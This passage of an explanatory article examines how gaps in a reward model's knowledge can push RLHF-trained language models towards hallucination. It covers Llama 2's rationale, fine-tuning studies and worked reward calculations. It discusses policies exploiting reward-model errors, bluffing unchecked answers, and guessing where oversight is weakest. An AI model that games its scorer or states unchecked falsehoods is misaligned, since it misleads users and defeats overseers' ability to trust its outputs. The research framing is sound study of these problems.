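# Knowledge mismatch between a reward model and the policy it trains

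## What are a reward model and a policy, and what can one know that the other does not?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements of their answers. The policy is the language model being trained, and it writes the answers. The reward model reads a prompt and an answer and returns a number that estimates how much a human judge would like the answer. Training then shifts the policy towards answers with high numbers. RLHF had become the central way of fine-tuning leading language models by 2023, when *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues) surveyed its weaknesses.

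A reward model and the policy it trains can have different facts available. For example, a policy may write that a village church dates from 1340, and the reward model must score the answer even if it has no means of telling whether the date is right. A knowledge mismatch is a difference in what the two models can use to judge whether an answer is true. Meta started the reward models for Llama 2, its 2023 family of language models, from saved copies of the chat model, partly because a reward model with less knowledge than the chat model might favour hallucinations.

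### The training loop

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI developed InstructGPT, a descendant of GPT-3. The team began with a pretrained model, which had learned to predict the next word across a large body of internet text. About 40 contractors wrote sample answers to prompts, and the team fine-tuned the model to imitate those answers, which produced a supervised fine-tuned model. Labelers then ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt. A labeler is the person whose judgements the reward model learns to predict, though in other projects it may be an AI system. A ranking of four answers yields six pairs and a ranking of nine yields 36, each pair with a preferred answer and a rejected one.

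The reward model learns from these pairs by minimising a loss, a number that is large when its predictions are poor. For a single pair the loss is

−log σ( r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r) )

where x is the prompt, y_c the answer the labeler chose, y_r the answer the labeler rejected, and r(x, y) the score that the reward model returns for answer y to prompt x. The symbol σ stands for the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1, and log is the natural logarithm. The difference between the two scores therefore acts as a prediction of the labeler's choice. With equal scores the predicted probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the chosen answer scores two points higher, the probability rises to 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13; if it scores two points lower, the loss is 2.13.

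The reward model is trained to predict the labeler's choice, whether or not the chosen answer is true. A labeler who cannot tell a true answer from a false one will choose on other grounds, and the reward model learns to predict those choices too. InstructGPT's labelers agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons. According to Casper and colleagues, labelers can misjudge answers because they have little time, lack relevant information, or find the task too hard to judge. They cite an experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which people checking machine-written summaries missed over half of the critical errors, even with no time limit.

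Once the reward model is ready, the policy starts as a copy of the supervised fine-tuned model and training adjusts it to maximise

E[ r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x) ) ]

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the policy produces answer y to prompt x, and π_SFT(y|x) is the probability that the supervised fine-tuned model would have produced the same answer. E denotes the average over training prompts and over answers that the policy itself writes. The number β, zero or more, sets the price of drifting from the starting point. An answer that has become ten times as likely as it was at the start costs 2.3β, and averaged over the policy's answers the log ratio is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. The OpenAI team added the penalty because a policy that chases the score without restraint tends to find answers that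 exploit the reward model's errors. (They also tried a version with an extra term that rewards the policy for continuing to predict ordinary text well.)

Labelers take no part in this last stage. InstructGPT's reinforcement learning used 31,000 prompts without any human labels, so the reward model scored answers that nobody had read. Developers can collect new comparisons of the updated policy's answers and repeat the cycle, but within a round the score is the only signal of quality the policy receives, so errors in the score directly affect its training.

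### From language model to reward model

A reward model is usually a language model with a different last layer. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) gives a convenient decomposition. The bulk of a language model, its backbone, turns a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) into a list of numbers, the hidden representation h. A final matrix then converts h into one score for every token in the vocabulary, and those scores determine the next token. To make a reward model, developers remove the matrix and put a single row of weights w in its place, so that

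r(x, y) = w · h

with h taken at the last token of the answer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on the method, describes this small linear head as the most common design.

Replacing the language model's output matrix with a reward head changes only a small share of its weights. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a hidden representation of 4,000 numbers, the output matrix has 200 million weights and the reward head has 4,000, while the backbone has billions. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024), a reproduction of an early OpenAI summarisation project, the reward head starts from small random values and all other weights come from the supervised fine-tuned model. The backbone therefore still contains the facts it stored during pretraining when reward training begins. Reward training then adjusts the backbone too, so it matches the original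 only at the start.

The chain of checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) from which a model descends is its lineage. For the procedure above the family tree looks like this:

```
base model
└── supervised fine-tuned model
    ├── reward model   (new output layer, trained on comparisons)
    └── chat model     (trained against the reward model's scores)
```

The policy is the chat model during training. It and the reward model can both start from the same pretrained model. Developers can also start the reward model from a chat checkpoint of that model, or from a model in a different family.

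A reward model and a policy from the same family can still differ in what they know, because families contain models of different sizes. For InstructGPT, OpenAI used only reward models with 6 billion weights, even for the policy with 175 billion, because they saved computation and training a reward model at the larger size could be unstable. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. Within Google's Gemma 3 family, the model with 1 billion weights showed no sign of having stored 85% of the facts, compared with 23% for the model with 27 billion.

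### Who can know what

The reward model's training signal comes from a labeler, so what the labeler knows also matters. The labeler, the reward model and the policy can each have information that another lacks, and this can happen in several ways.

One kind of knowledge is stored in the weights. It consists of facts that a model learned in training and can use without being shown them. For a human labeler, the equivalent is memory. Suppose someone asks where the band Oasis played its first gig. A large policy may have stored the answer, the Boardwalk club in Manchester, while a small reward model has not. A labeler with no interest in British pop may not know it either.

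Knowledge in the context is whatever is in a model's input at the time. Suppose someone asks when the last bus leaves tonight, and a policy with a search tool finds the timetable and answers 23:10. A reward model that reads only the question and the reply doesn't have the timetable, even if its weights match the policy's exactly. The labeler can look up the time on a phone. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic measured a similar effect in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. They trained models to predict, from a trivia question alone, the probability that they would answer it correctly. The predicted probability rose when the researchers added a relevant source document to the input.

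The remaining difference is reasoning time. Most people cannot tell at a glance what day of the week 3 March 1998 was, but they can work it out with pencil and paper. A language model that writes out intermediate steps can work through a problem in a similar way. A reward model with a numeric head reads the prompt and answer in one pass and returns a score without writing any steps of its own.

Extra time also helps models recall plain facts, which is less obvious because a model either stored a fact or did not. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested this with models whose reasoning can be switched on and off without changing the weights. Reasoning raised the share of questions that a model answered correctly at least once in up to 100 attempts, in some cases nearly doubling it. Part of the gain came from computation alone. When the researchers replaced Gemini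 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the phrase "Let me think." repeated to the same length, accuracy on a set of hard factual questions was 26.2%, compared with 20.6% without reasoning. The rest of the gain seems to come from the model writing down related facts, which make the answer easier to produce. Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that models built for reasoning had stored but could not produce directly.

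The benefit has limits. Filler beyond about 2,000 tokens made results worse on the same questions, and reasoning that contained invented facts was substantially more likely to end in a wrong answer. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports gains of only 1.1 and 1.3 percentage points on two trivia sets from telling a reasoning model to think step by step. But that model already reasons without the instruction, so the result is weak evidence about how much reasoning helps compared with none. The gap between a policy that reasons before answering and a reward model that does not could be considerable, and giving the two identical weights would not close it.

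### Testing what a model knows

To say that a model "knows" something is shorthand for a result on some test, and researchers use several.

The most direct way to test what a model knows is repeated sampling, which means asking the same question many times, with some randomness in the output, and counting the correct answers. Kadavath and colleagues treat the fraction correct as the true probability that the model knows the answer. Calderon and colleagues draw eight responses per question and distinguish encoding a fact from knowing it. A model *encodes* a fact if it usually completes the statement correctly when given the Wikipedia passage that leads up to it. It *knows* the fact only if it usually answers four separate questions correctly, covering two phrasings and both directions (where did Oasis first play, and who first played at the Boardwalk). By these tests, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro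 encoded 95–98% of the facts but could not reliably produce a quarter to a third of them without reasoning.

A base model has not yet learned to answer questions in conversation, so researchers first show it a few solved examples, a method called few-shot prompting. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, used this method to draw 12 answers to each trivia question from the pretrained Llama 2 7B, then counted the wrong ones. A high count marks an unfamiliar input, a question that needs facts the pretrained model does not have. Because the test uses the base model, it measures what the model learned in pretraining, before any fine-tuning changed how the model answers.

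Researchers can also ask the model to rate itself. Kadavath and colleagues showed models a question with a proposed answer and recorded the probability they gave to the word "True". The models separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, and larger models did better. A cruder version asks only whether the model knows the answer. Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, asked this and the trivia question in separate conversations. On questions where the models said they didn't know the answer, GPT-5.2 was still right 54% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right 82% of the time. On questions where GPT-5.2 said it did know, it was wrong 12% of the time. Simple agreement rates can hide this weakness, because a model that is right 90% of the time and always says yes will appear to judge itself correctly 90% of the time.

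These tests disagree about whether a model "knows" a fact because they require different things. Sampling requires the model to produce the answer, whereas self-rating requires it to recognise one or to predict its own success. Phrasing and reasoning time also shift the results. In *Inside-Out*, for example, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 2 9B which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus whose model number is also the name of a BMW engine. The model gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo" 0.01, and in 1,000 attempts it never produced the reference answer, "Volvo Buses". But when asked to judge candidate answers as true or false, it rated "Volvo Buses" at 0.98, level with the false "BMW Group". A simple classifier that the researchers trained on the model's hidden representations ranked both correct answers above all four wrong ones.

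A reward model is harder to test than a policy because its new output layer produces scores instead of text, so it can't write an answer or rate one as "True". Sampling and self-rating work only on the language model it came from. *Inside-Out* defines knowledge of a question as the share of all possible correct-incorrect answer pairs in which the correct answer scores higher. This definition works with any method of scoring answers, including a reward model. If the share is low, the facts may be missing from the weights, or they may be present without affecting the score.

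## What does the argument claim, and where does it come from?

Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) explain in three sentences of *LLAMA 2*, the paper that introduced Llama 2, why Meta started its reward models from chat model checkpoints. They write that this lets both models benefit from what pretraining taught them, and summarise the result as "the reward model 'knows' what the chat model knows." They add that it prevents an information mismatch between the two models, which could lead to favouring hallucinations.

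With the unstated steps filled in, the argument runs as follows:

1. A language model acquires most of its factual knowledge in pretraining.
2. A reward model that starts from a chat model's checkpoint inherits that knowledge, so it has the same facts in its weights as the chat model.
3. A reward model that lacks some of the policy's facts cannot always tell a true answer from a false one, and may give the false one the higher score.
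4. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely.

Conclusion: starting the reward model from a chat checkpoint removes one way in which training could encourage hallucinations.

Touvron and colleagues do not explain how a mismatch would favour false answers, and in this passage they report no experiment comparing starting points for the reward model. Such an experiment would train two reward models on the same preferences, one starting from the chat checkpoint and one from a less knowledgeable model, then train a policy against each and count the false statements each policy makes.

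If the reward model and the policy start from the same checkpoint, the reward model inherits only the knowledge stored in the weights, and it may still not use an inherited fact when scoring. The researcher Paul Christiano had earlier discussed this difficulty as "informed oversight".

### The rest of the Llama 2 paper

The paper also indicates that giving the reward model and the chat model a shared starting point was not enough to keep the scores accurate. Meta collected more than 1.4 million preference comparisons in weekly batches. Before each new round of tuning, the team gathered comparisons of answers from the latest chat model, because a reward model can quickly lose accuracy on answers unlike those in its training data.

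The paper also gives evidence that broad knowledge is distinct from skill at predicting preferences. The team held out 1,000 comparisons from each batch and measured how often a scorer picked the same answer as the labeler, where guessing would give 50%. Meta's helpfulness reward model agreed with the helpfulness labels 63.2% of the time. GPT-4, which was not trained on the labels and was only told to choose the better answer, agreed 58.6% of the time. Yet GPT-4 was more knowledgeable by most measures. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in academic and professional subjects, it scored 86.4%, compared with 68.9% for the largest Llama 2 model.

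This does not show that GPT-4 was worse at spotting false statements, because a scorer would agree less with the labels if it marked down a false answer that the labeler liked. General ability did help, since GPT-4 did better than two publicly available reward models, which agreed with the labels 52.8% and 53.8% of the time. Larger Llama 2 reward models also predicted the labels better than smaller ones trained on similar amounts of data, though larger models have other advantages besides knowing more facts.

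Meta's method for training the smaller chat models introduced a different mismatch. In a procedure called rejection sampling, the chat model with 70 billion weights wrote several answers to each prompt, a reward model scored them, and the team fine-tuned the chat model on the best one. The team also fine-tuned the smaller chat models on these selected answers. Before fine-tuning, the 70-billion-weight model averaged 63.6% on two sets of factual questions and the 7-billion-weight model averaged 48.9%, so the selected answers probably included facts the smaller model lacked. Touvron and colleagues left studying the effect of this transfer to future work.

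The Llama 2 team was more careful about the model's knowledge when training it to stay in character through a conversation. The training needed a list of public figures to imitate, and the team had Llama 2-Chat generate it so that no instruction would name someone who had not appeared in its training data.

### An older argument about imitation

In April 2023 John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who led a team working on ChatGPT, gave a talk at UC Berkeley called *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: Progress and Challenges*. According to The Decoder, an AI news site, Schulman said that a language model contains a kind of knowledge graph, a network of facts from its training data, and that fine-tuning teaches the model to turn that graph into answers.

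Suppose the fine-tuning data include a question about the genre of Star Wars, with the answer "Sci-Fi". A model that already has this fact learns to answer from stored knowledge. Now suppose another question asks for the title of the Han Solo spin-off film, and the model has never come across *Solo*. The sample answer is correct, but training on it teaches the model to name a film when it has no title to retrieve. The people who write the examples can't easily avoid this, because they usually don't know which facts the model has. Schulman expected the same problem when a small model is trained on ChatGPT's answers.

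Yoav Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, set out the argument at more length that month and credited it to Schulman. He applied it to questions that a model must answer from its own knowledge, leaving aside creative writing and work on a supplied text. When the model doesn't know the answer in a training example, it may memorise that question and answer, which does little harm or good, but if it generalises from the example, it learns to make things up.

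Goldberg concluded that developers need reinforcement learning for such questions. The model then writes its own answers, and the ones it makes up score badly in the long run because they are usually wrong. He suggested very high scores for correct answers, medium-low scores for abstaining and strongly negative scores for errors, but warned that the balance would be hard to get right.

One reader objected that in OpenAI's InstructGPT results, the supervised model hallucinated less than the models trained with reinforcement learning. Another replied that this was true only of the largest model. In any case, InstructGPT's labelers were looking for invented details in tasks such as summarising a supplied text, and Goldberg's argument doesn't cover those tasks. A more direct objection was that fine-tuning can change all of a model's weights, so it might teach the missing fact, just as pretraining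 does.

### Tests of the older argument

Fine-tuning can teach missing facts, but it is slow and has a drawback. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) studied this with Google's PaLM 2-S in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They trace the conjecture past Schulman to a 2021 post by Leo Gao, *Behavior Cloning Is Miscalibrated*. The team drew 170 answers from the base model to each factual question and classed the question as unknown if none was correct. They then fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of known and unknown questions.

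The model learned the unknown examples much more slowly than the known ones. The unknown examples did almost no harm when the researchers stopped training after 5 to 10 passes through the data, when accuracy on a separate set of questions was highest. After 50 passes, the model had learned every example, and the unknown ones had done a lot of harm. A model trained only on unknown examples scored 37.5% on the test questions at the early stopping point and 25.8% at the end. Between those two points, its accuracy on questions that the base model had answered reliably fell from 95.6% to 55.8%.

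Across all the datasets, a simple formula fitted the results well:

accuracy ≈ 36.9 + 7.3 · (N_known / N) − 8.3 · (N_unknown / N)

Accuracy is in percent, N is the number of training examples, and N_known and N_unknown are the numbers of known and unknown examples that the model has learned. Replacing a tenth of the dataset, from learned known examples to learned unknown ones, lowers accuracy by about 1.6 points. Accuracy also fell on kinds of question that were absent from the fine-tuning data. For example, learning new facts about where places are could make the model worse at saying who founded a company.

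The fine-tuned model answered every question, so these accuracy figures do not directly test whether a model learns to guess when it should abstain. A fall in accuracy shows that the model could no longer produce answers it had known. In a separate run, Gekhman and colleagues replaced the answers to unknown training questions with "I don't know". After full training, the model answered 55.6% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. With the original answers, it answered everything and got 38.8% right. These two accuracy figures cover different sets of questions, but with the "I don't know" answers, accuracy was the same early and late in training, so the damage from long training had largely gone. The study used one model and short answers, so it is unclear how far the results extend to longer writing.

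Wee and Baghdadi (2024), in *Exploring the Knowledge Mismatch Hypothesis*, ran a test closer to Schulman's prediction about small models. They asked two of Meta's first LLaMA models, with 7 billion and 13 billion weights, the same trivia questions. For each model, they built a dataset that kept its correct answers and replaced its wrong ones with "I don't know". They then fine-tuned the smaller model on each dataset separately. It gave 125% more wrong answers with the larger model's data than with its own, averaged over measurements after each of five passes through the data.

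| Replies by the 7-billion model after five passes | Wrong | Correct | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on its own answers | 426 | 6,614 | 10,484 |
| Fine-tuned on the 13-billion model's answers | 1,134 | 7,475 | 8,915 |

Among the questions that the small model chose to answer, the error rate rose from 6% to 13%. But the larger model had answered more of the training questions correctly, so its dataset contained fewer examples of "I don't know". The small model may only have learned to abstain less often, regardless of what it knew. In the table, the extra correct answers outnumber the extra wrong ones. A control dataset could separate the two explanations by keeping the number of "I don't know" answers the same while changing which questions receive them.

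Kang, Wallace and colleagues found that a fine-tuned model tends to answer unfamiliar questions the way unfamiliar examples were answered in its fine-tuning data. This is close to the behaviour Schulman described, and it helps explain why relabelling examples as "I don't know" can work.

Schulman's account is less successful at explaining why models lose facts they already had. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) repeated the earlier experiment with Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models, using 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. In the smallest model, accuracy on known facts outside the training data peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the unknown facts. Accuracy stayed level when the researchers left out the unknown facts.

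To find the cause, the team invented places and assigned each one to a real country. Some had plausible names, such as "Bergadena", a blend of Bergamo and Pasadena, while others had random codes. Learning a million facts about the plausible names lowered accuracy on known facts by 39 points, whereas learning facts about the random codes lowered it by at most 4 points at any scale. The two kinds should have done similar damage if fine-tuning simply taught a habit of answering without knowledge. With 10,000 facts, the drop in accuracy grew from 2.1 to 10.3 points as the model's internal representations of the invented names became more like those of real cities.

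Kaplan and colleagues conclude that new facts interfere with stored facts about similar things. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) summarises related evidence from Sun and colleagues (2025) that after a model learns a new fact, the answer becomes more probable even in irrelevant contexts.

Interference is a good explanation for forgetting, but Schulman could still be right about guessing. Kaplan and colleagues measured the loss of known facts, not how often a model guesses when it should abstain. A model could have learned to guess about places with strange codes without starting to guess about places with ordinary names.

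The forgetting is largely avoidable. Kaplan and colleagues added a penalty for moving away from the outputs of an earlier copy of the model, which reduced the loss of accuracy on known facts from about 15 points to about 2. The model still learned almost as many new facts. They also tested Alpaca, a dataset of the kind Schulman had warned about, in which a more capable model's answers are used to train a smaller one. Ordinary fine-tuning on Alpaca left accuracy on known facts 7.4 points below its peak and 2.6 points below where it started. With the penalty, accuracy ended 1.7 points below its peak and 3.1 points above where it started.

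### From the writer to the scorer

Schulman and Goldberg were concerned about a writer who knows facts the policy lacks, while the Llama 2 argument is about a reward model that lacks facts the policy has. In the earlier example of the village church that dates from 1340, a local historian might put the date in a sample answer for supervised fine-tuning. A model that lacks the fact may then learn to supply a date whenever someone asks about a church. In reinforcement learning, the policy has no date to copy. It writes some answers with 1340 and some with 1430, and a reward model that lacks the fact may score the wrong date higher, even when the policy has the right one stored.

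Goldberg's case for reinforcement learning depends on the scorer giving invented answers bad scores, which it can do only if it recognises them. Schulman had noticed that human labelers may lack the information to verify a claim. The Decoder quotes him as saying that RLHF relies on "what's convincing, what sounds right". Touvron and colleagues raise a similar concern about the reward model, which takes the labeler's place.

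Both kinds of mismatch can arise in the same training run. When Meta's 70-billion-parameter chat model learned from its own selected answers, the model writing the answers and the policy had much the same knowledge, so only the reward model could lack knowledge that the policy had. The smaller chat models learned from answers written by a model that knew more than they did, and starting the reward model from a chat checkpoint does not fix that mismatch.

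The experiments on supervised fine-tuning support the Llama 2 argument only by analogy, because they changed the answers that a model learned to imitate and none of them trained a reward model. Someone who writes training answers can do harm by knowing more than the policy, but a reward model that knows more should be better at catching the policy's errors. If the aim is to avoid rewarding hallucinations, the Llama 2 argument gives no reason to prefer a reward model with the same knowledge as the policy over one with more.

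## Why would a reward model that knows less reward confident falsehoods?

Averaging is the most likely reason that missing knowledge in a reward model raises the score of a false answer. A reward model has to give the same score to all answers it cannot tell apart, and training pulls that score towards their average label. If most of the confident claims about village churches in its training data were correct, a confident false claim about a village church also gets a high score, because the model cannot distinguish it from the correct ones.

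### From labels to an average

Suppose labelers can check every claim, and they rate a confident answer +1 if it is correct and −1 if it is false. The reward model has no facts about these churches and nothing in the wording separates true dates from false ones, so it must settle on one score s for all of them. In the training data, 70% of the dates are correct. If training minimises the squared error, the average loss is

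0.7 · (s − 1)² + 0.3 · (s + 1)²

which is smallest at s = 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, the average label. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove a general version of this result. They call anything that affects the labels but is missing from the model's input "hidden context", such as who the labeler was. A reward model does read the claim about the church, but without the relevant fact the claim's truth is just as hidden.

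Reward models usually learn from comparisons instead of ratings, which changes the kind of average their scores reflect. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that, with the standard loss for comparisons, the scores rank answers by Borda count, which here means an answer's average chance of winning against the alternatives. A labeler who can check the date prefers a correct date to "I don't know", and "I don't know" to a wrong date. A confident date that is correct 70% of the time therefore beats abstaining in 70% of comparisons, and the loss is smallest when the date scores log(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85 points higher than "I don't know".

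Training on ratings and training on comparisons both favour the confident date here, but they can disagree when a wrong answer is much worse than abstaining. If a wrong date is worth −4, the average value of a date is 0.7 − 1.2 = −0.5, and a reward model trained on ratings would favour abstaining. Comparisons record only which answer the labeler preferred, so a reward model trained on them would still score the date 0.85 points higher than abstaining. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes the Borda count as favouring broadly acceptable options over strongly supported ones.

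The two methods rank answers in the same order if the hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every answer. Confident claims and abstentions don't meet this condition, because the hidden truth changes the value of a confident claim, such as a date, but not the value of "I don't know". Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method that uses only comparisons can always rank answers by their average value.

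### A worked example

Ratings make the arithmetic simpler. As before, a correct claim is worth +1, a false one −1 and abstaining 0, and 70% of the confident answers to obscure questions in the training data were correct.

A policy that is 40% sure of its answer should abstain, because the true value of answering is 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2. But an uninformed reward model gives 0.4 for the answer and 0 for abstaining. It would give the same 0.4 if the policy were 90% sure, or if the policy had the right date stored and wrote a different one.

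With an informed scorer, the best choice depends on how sure the policy is. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes a common arrangement, in which a correct answer earns a positive reward, abstaining earns nothing and a wrong answer costs a fixed amount λ. If a correct answer earns 1 and the policy is right with probability c, answering pays when c − λ(1 − c) > 0, or

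c > λ / (1 + λ)

With λ = 1, the policy should answer only if it is more than 50% sure. If the reward model is uninformed, the expected reward no longer depends on c, so guessing always earns more reward than abstaining.

The penalty for drifting from the supervised fine-tuned model limits how far the policy moves. Under the objective used for InstructGPT, the best policy's odds of answering instead of abstaining are the supervised model's odds multiplied by e^(0.4/β). With β = 0.1, that is a factor of about 55. A policy that initially abstained on 95% of obscure questions would end up answering about 74% of them.

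### When the reward model recognises some false claims

Real reward models will usually have some of the relevant facts. Suppose the reward model recognises a false claim with probability q, gives it −1, and never rejects a true claim. Out of every 100 confident answers in the training data, 70 are true and 30(1 − q) are false but unrecognised. The average label in this remaining group, and so the score of any claim that the reward model fails to reject, is

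u = (0.4 + 0.3q) / (1 − 0.3q)

The score u rises with q because the reward model removes more of the false claims from the group. A better-informed reward model therefore gives a higher reward to each falsehood it misses, but it misses fewer of them. A claim that the policy knows to be false earns −q + (1 − q)u on average. This average falls to zero at q = 0.4/1.1, or about 0.36, and is negative above that.

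| Share of false claims recognised (q) | Score of an unrecognised claim | Average pay for a claim the policy knows is false | Average pay for a claim the policy is 40% sure of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.19 | 0.31 |
| 0.36 | 0.57 | 0.00 | 0.23 |
| 0.60 | 0.71 | −0.32 | 0.09 |
| 0.74 | 0.80 | −0.53 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 1.00 | −1.00 | −0.20 |

Guesses are harder to deter than known falsehoods because they are sometimes right. A guess that the policy is 40% sure of is worth making until the reward model detects 74% of false claims. As the policy's confidence approaches 50%, the detection rate needed to deter a guess approaches 100%.

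If the policy knows the right answer, much less detection is enough to give it an incentive to answer truthfully. The true date always earns u, while a false date earns less on average whenever q is above zero.

The threshold for known falsehoods also depends on the training data. If a share p of the confident answers was correct, the threshold is (2p − 1)/(3p − 1). It rises from 0.25 when 60% were correct to 0.47 when 90% were, because a falsehood gains more from being grouped with confident answers that are more often correct.

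### What the example assumes

The calculation treats q as the same for every false claim. If a reward model detects wrong dates for famous cathedrals but not for village churches, then q is zero for the churches, and the policy can learn this through reinforcement learning. The example also assumes that labelers judge every claim correctly. If they accepted a third of the false claims as true, the uninformed reward model would give a reward of 0.6 instead of 0.4.

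The example also assumes that the reward model stays fixed while the policy's mix of claims changes. Suppose the policy starts guessing more often and its share of correct answers falls from 70% to 45%. The fixed reward model still gives each answer 0.4, although the true average is now −0.1. A reward model fitted to fresh labels would give each answer −0.1. This would remove the reward for guessing, but it would also penalise the policy for giving dates it knows.

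*Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) shows how a fixed reward can have different effects as the policy changes. In one of the paper's tasks, a language model reads a short Python program and decides whether it has a bug. If the model answers "correct", it always receives a reward of b, even when the program has a bug, because nobody checks that answer. If it answers "buggy", it receives a reward of r only if it supplies an input on which the program fails.

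If the model finds a valid input with probability p, honesty earns more reward on average when pr > b. Bottman and Oblomkov measured p before reinforcement learning and tested this prediction on programs, logic puzzles and school mathematics. They counted a run as collapsed if the model gave the honest answer on at most 20% of the items where it could bluff. No run with pr/b above 1 collapsed.

When pr/b was just below 1, the result depended on whether the model improved in time. In four runs on logic puzzles with pr/b = 0.95, honesty fell at first and then recovered to between 68% and 85%. The model's success rate had risen from 0.77 to about 0.87, which was enough for honest answers to earn more reward. In a comparison group, honest answers were rewarded at random, at the model's original success rate, so improving at the puzzles did not increase their reward. Every run in that group below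 the threshold collapsed.

Rewards on one kind of question also affected answers to another. Learning to say "correct" about working programs, where it is the right answer, made the model say it more often about buggy ones. With pr/b = 1.25, a model trained on both kinds recognised only 26% of buggy programs after ten training steps. When the researchers trained it on buggy programs alone, it recognised 92%, though they ran this test only once. A policy rewarded for confident answers to easy questions might similarly become more confident on hard ones, even before the reward model makes any mistakes.

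The reward in these experiments was a fixed rule that the researchers designed to reward the unchecked answer. The results therefore support the part of the argument about incentives, but they do not show that a learned reward model averages over claims it can't check. Kang and colleagues measured something closer to that.

### How much the scorer needs to know

In the worked example, the reward model can miss more than half of all false claims, and the policy still can't raise its expected reward by stating claims it knows are false. Partial knowledge can therefore be enough to deter such claims, although it deters guesses less well.

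Facts that only the policy knows are dangerous because the policy can then know that a claim is false when the scorer does not. Extra knowledge in the scorer does no harm, since it raises q for the policy's mistaken guesses.

A reward model that knows more than the policy overall may still lack the facts it needs to score a particular answer. Arbital's *Informed oversight*, an online encyclopedia entry, says the score must be an efficient estimate of that answer's value relative to the policy, meaning that the policy should have no information that would let it predict when the score is too high or too low. A reward model may have ten times as many facts as the policy and still lack the date of one church that the policy came across in a local history. The entry adds that while writing an answer, a system may also think of something that a more capable overseer does not.

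A better-informed scorer gives the policy no dates to imitate, so it avoids the problem that Schulman described with a better-informed writer. If the policy's guesses are right one time in ten, guessing earns 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 on average. A correct guess may teach the policy that date, but the nine wrong guesses teach it to abstain.

This works only if abstaining earns more than being wrong. If both earn 0 and a correct answer earns 1, the same guesses earn 0.1 on average, so even a perfect scorer encourages guessing. *KARL* (2026) reports that binary rewards improved accuracy but eliminated abstention, and the models hallucinated often. *TruthRL* (2025) compared rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 for abstaining. The penalty led to more hallucination, the positive reward led to too much abstaining, and 0 gave the best balance.

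Even the payoffs in the worked example can fail. *KARL* found that with rewards of +1, 0 and −1, a model may abstain too much early in training. Once all its sampled answers to a question earn the same reward, the training method has no difference to learn from, and the model can get stuck. An informed scorer therefore doesn't guarantee good behaviour, though here the model errs by being too cautious.

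### Deterring falsehoods without more knowledge

A developer could change the size of the penalty without changing the reward model's knowledge. In *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*, Saunders proposed making the penalty inversely proportional to the chance of detection. The idea follows Jeremy Bentham, who argued in 1789 that a punishment must become more severe as it becomes less certain. In Saunders's example, a system writes essays using a library so large that its supervisor can check only a small part of it for plagiarism. If the supervisor rarely finds the book the system copied, the penalty must be very large when it does.

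In the worked example, a penalty of P makes a known falsehood unprofitable when

P > (1 − q)u / q

The penalty must be about 4 if the reward model detects 10% of false claims, and about 40 if it detects 1%. If it detects none, no penalty is large enough.

Large penalties also make false alarms do more harm. If the reward model recognises 1% of false claims but wrongly rejects 1% of true ones, a penalty of 40 lowers the average reward for a true claim by 0.4, which cancels almost all of the reward.

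Saunders identified two other side effects. A system that is unsure whether it has broken a rule becomes too cautious. For example, it may write about an obscure blog post instead of Shakespeare, because an essay on Shakespeare is more likely to resemble an existing book by accident. It may also prefer faults that are hard to detect. Both effects could appear with factual claims. For instance, a policy might guess only about subjects the reward model knows least about. Saunders's method also requires an estimate of the chance of detection, though a lower bound is enough to deter known violations.

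Bottman and Oblomkov's results show that strong incentives for honesty can cause new errors. They raised the reward for correctly identifying a bug until pr/b reached 3. Two code models then identified 93% and 87% of buggy programs, but they recognised only 45% and 52% of working programs as correct, down from 80% and 74% before training. With pr/b = 2, both models' accuracy on working programs ended close to where it had started. The experiment changed a reward instead of a penalty, but raising either one widens the gap between the payoffs.

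Another approach is to score uncertain claims pessimistically. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models that return a range of possible values for each answer. They tested these models on prompts designed to make a chatbot give a harmful response. A standard reward model scored the harmful response above the safe one on 25% of these prompts. The best of the new models, using a value near the bottom of the range, did so on 13%. Its accuracy in judging helpfulness was 66%, compared with 68% for the standard model.

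Pessimism would do more harm in the church example. Because 30% of the labels are −1, a score taken from the bottom 1% of the range would be −1 for every date. The policy would stop inventing dates, but it would also stop giving the dates it knows.

### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

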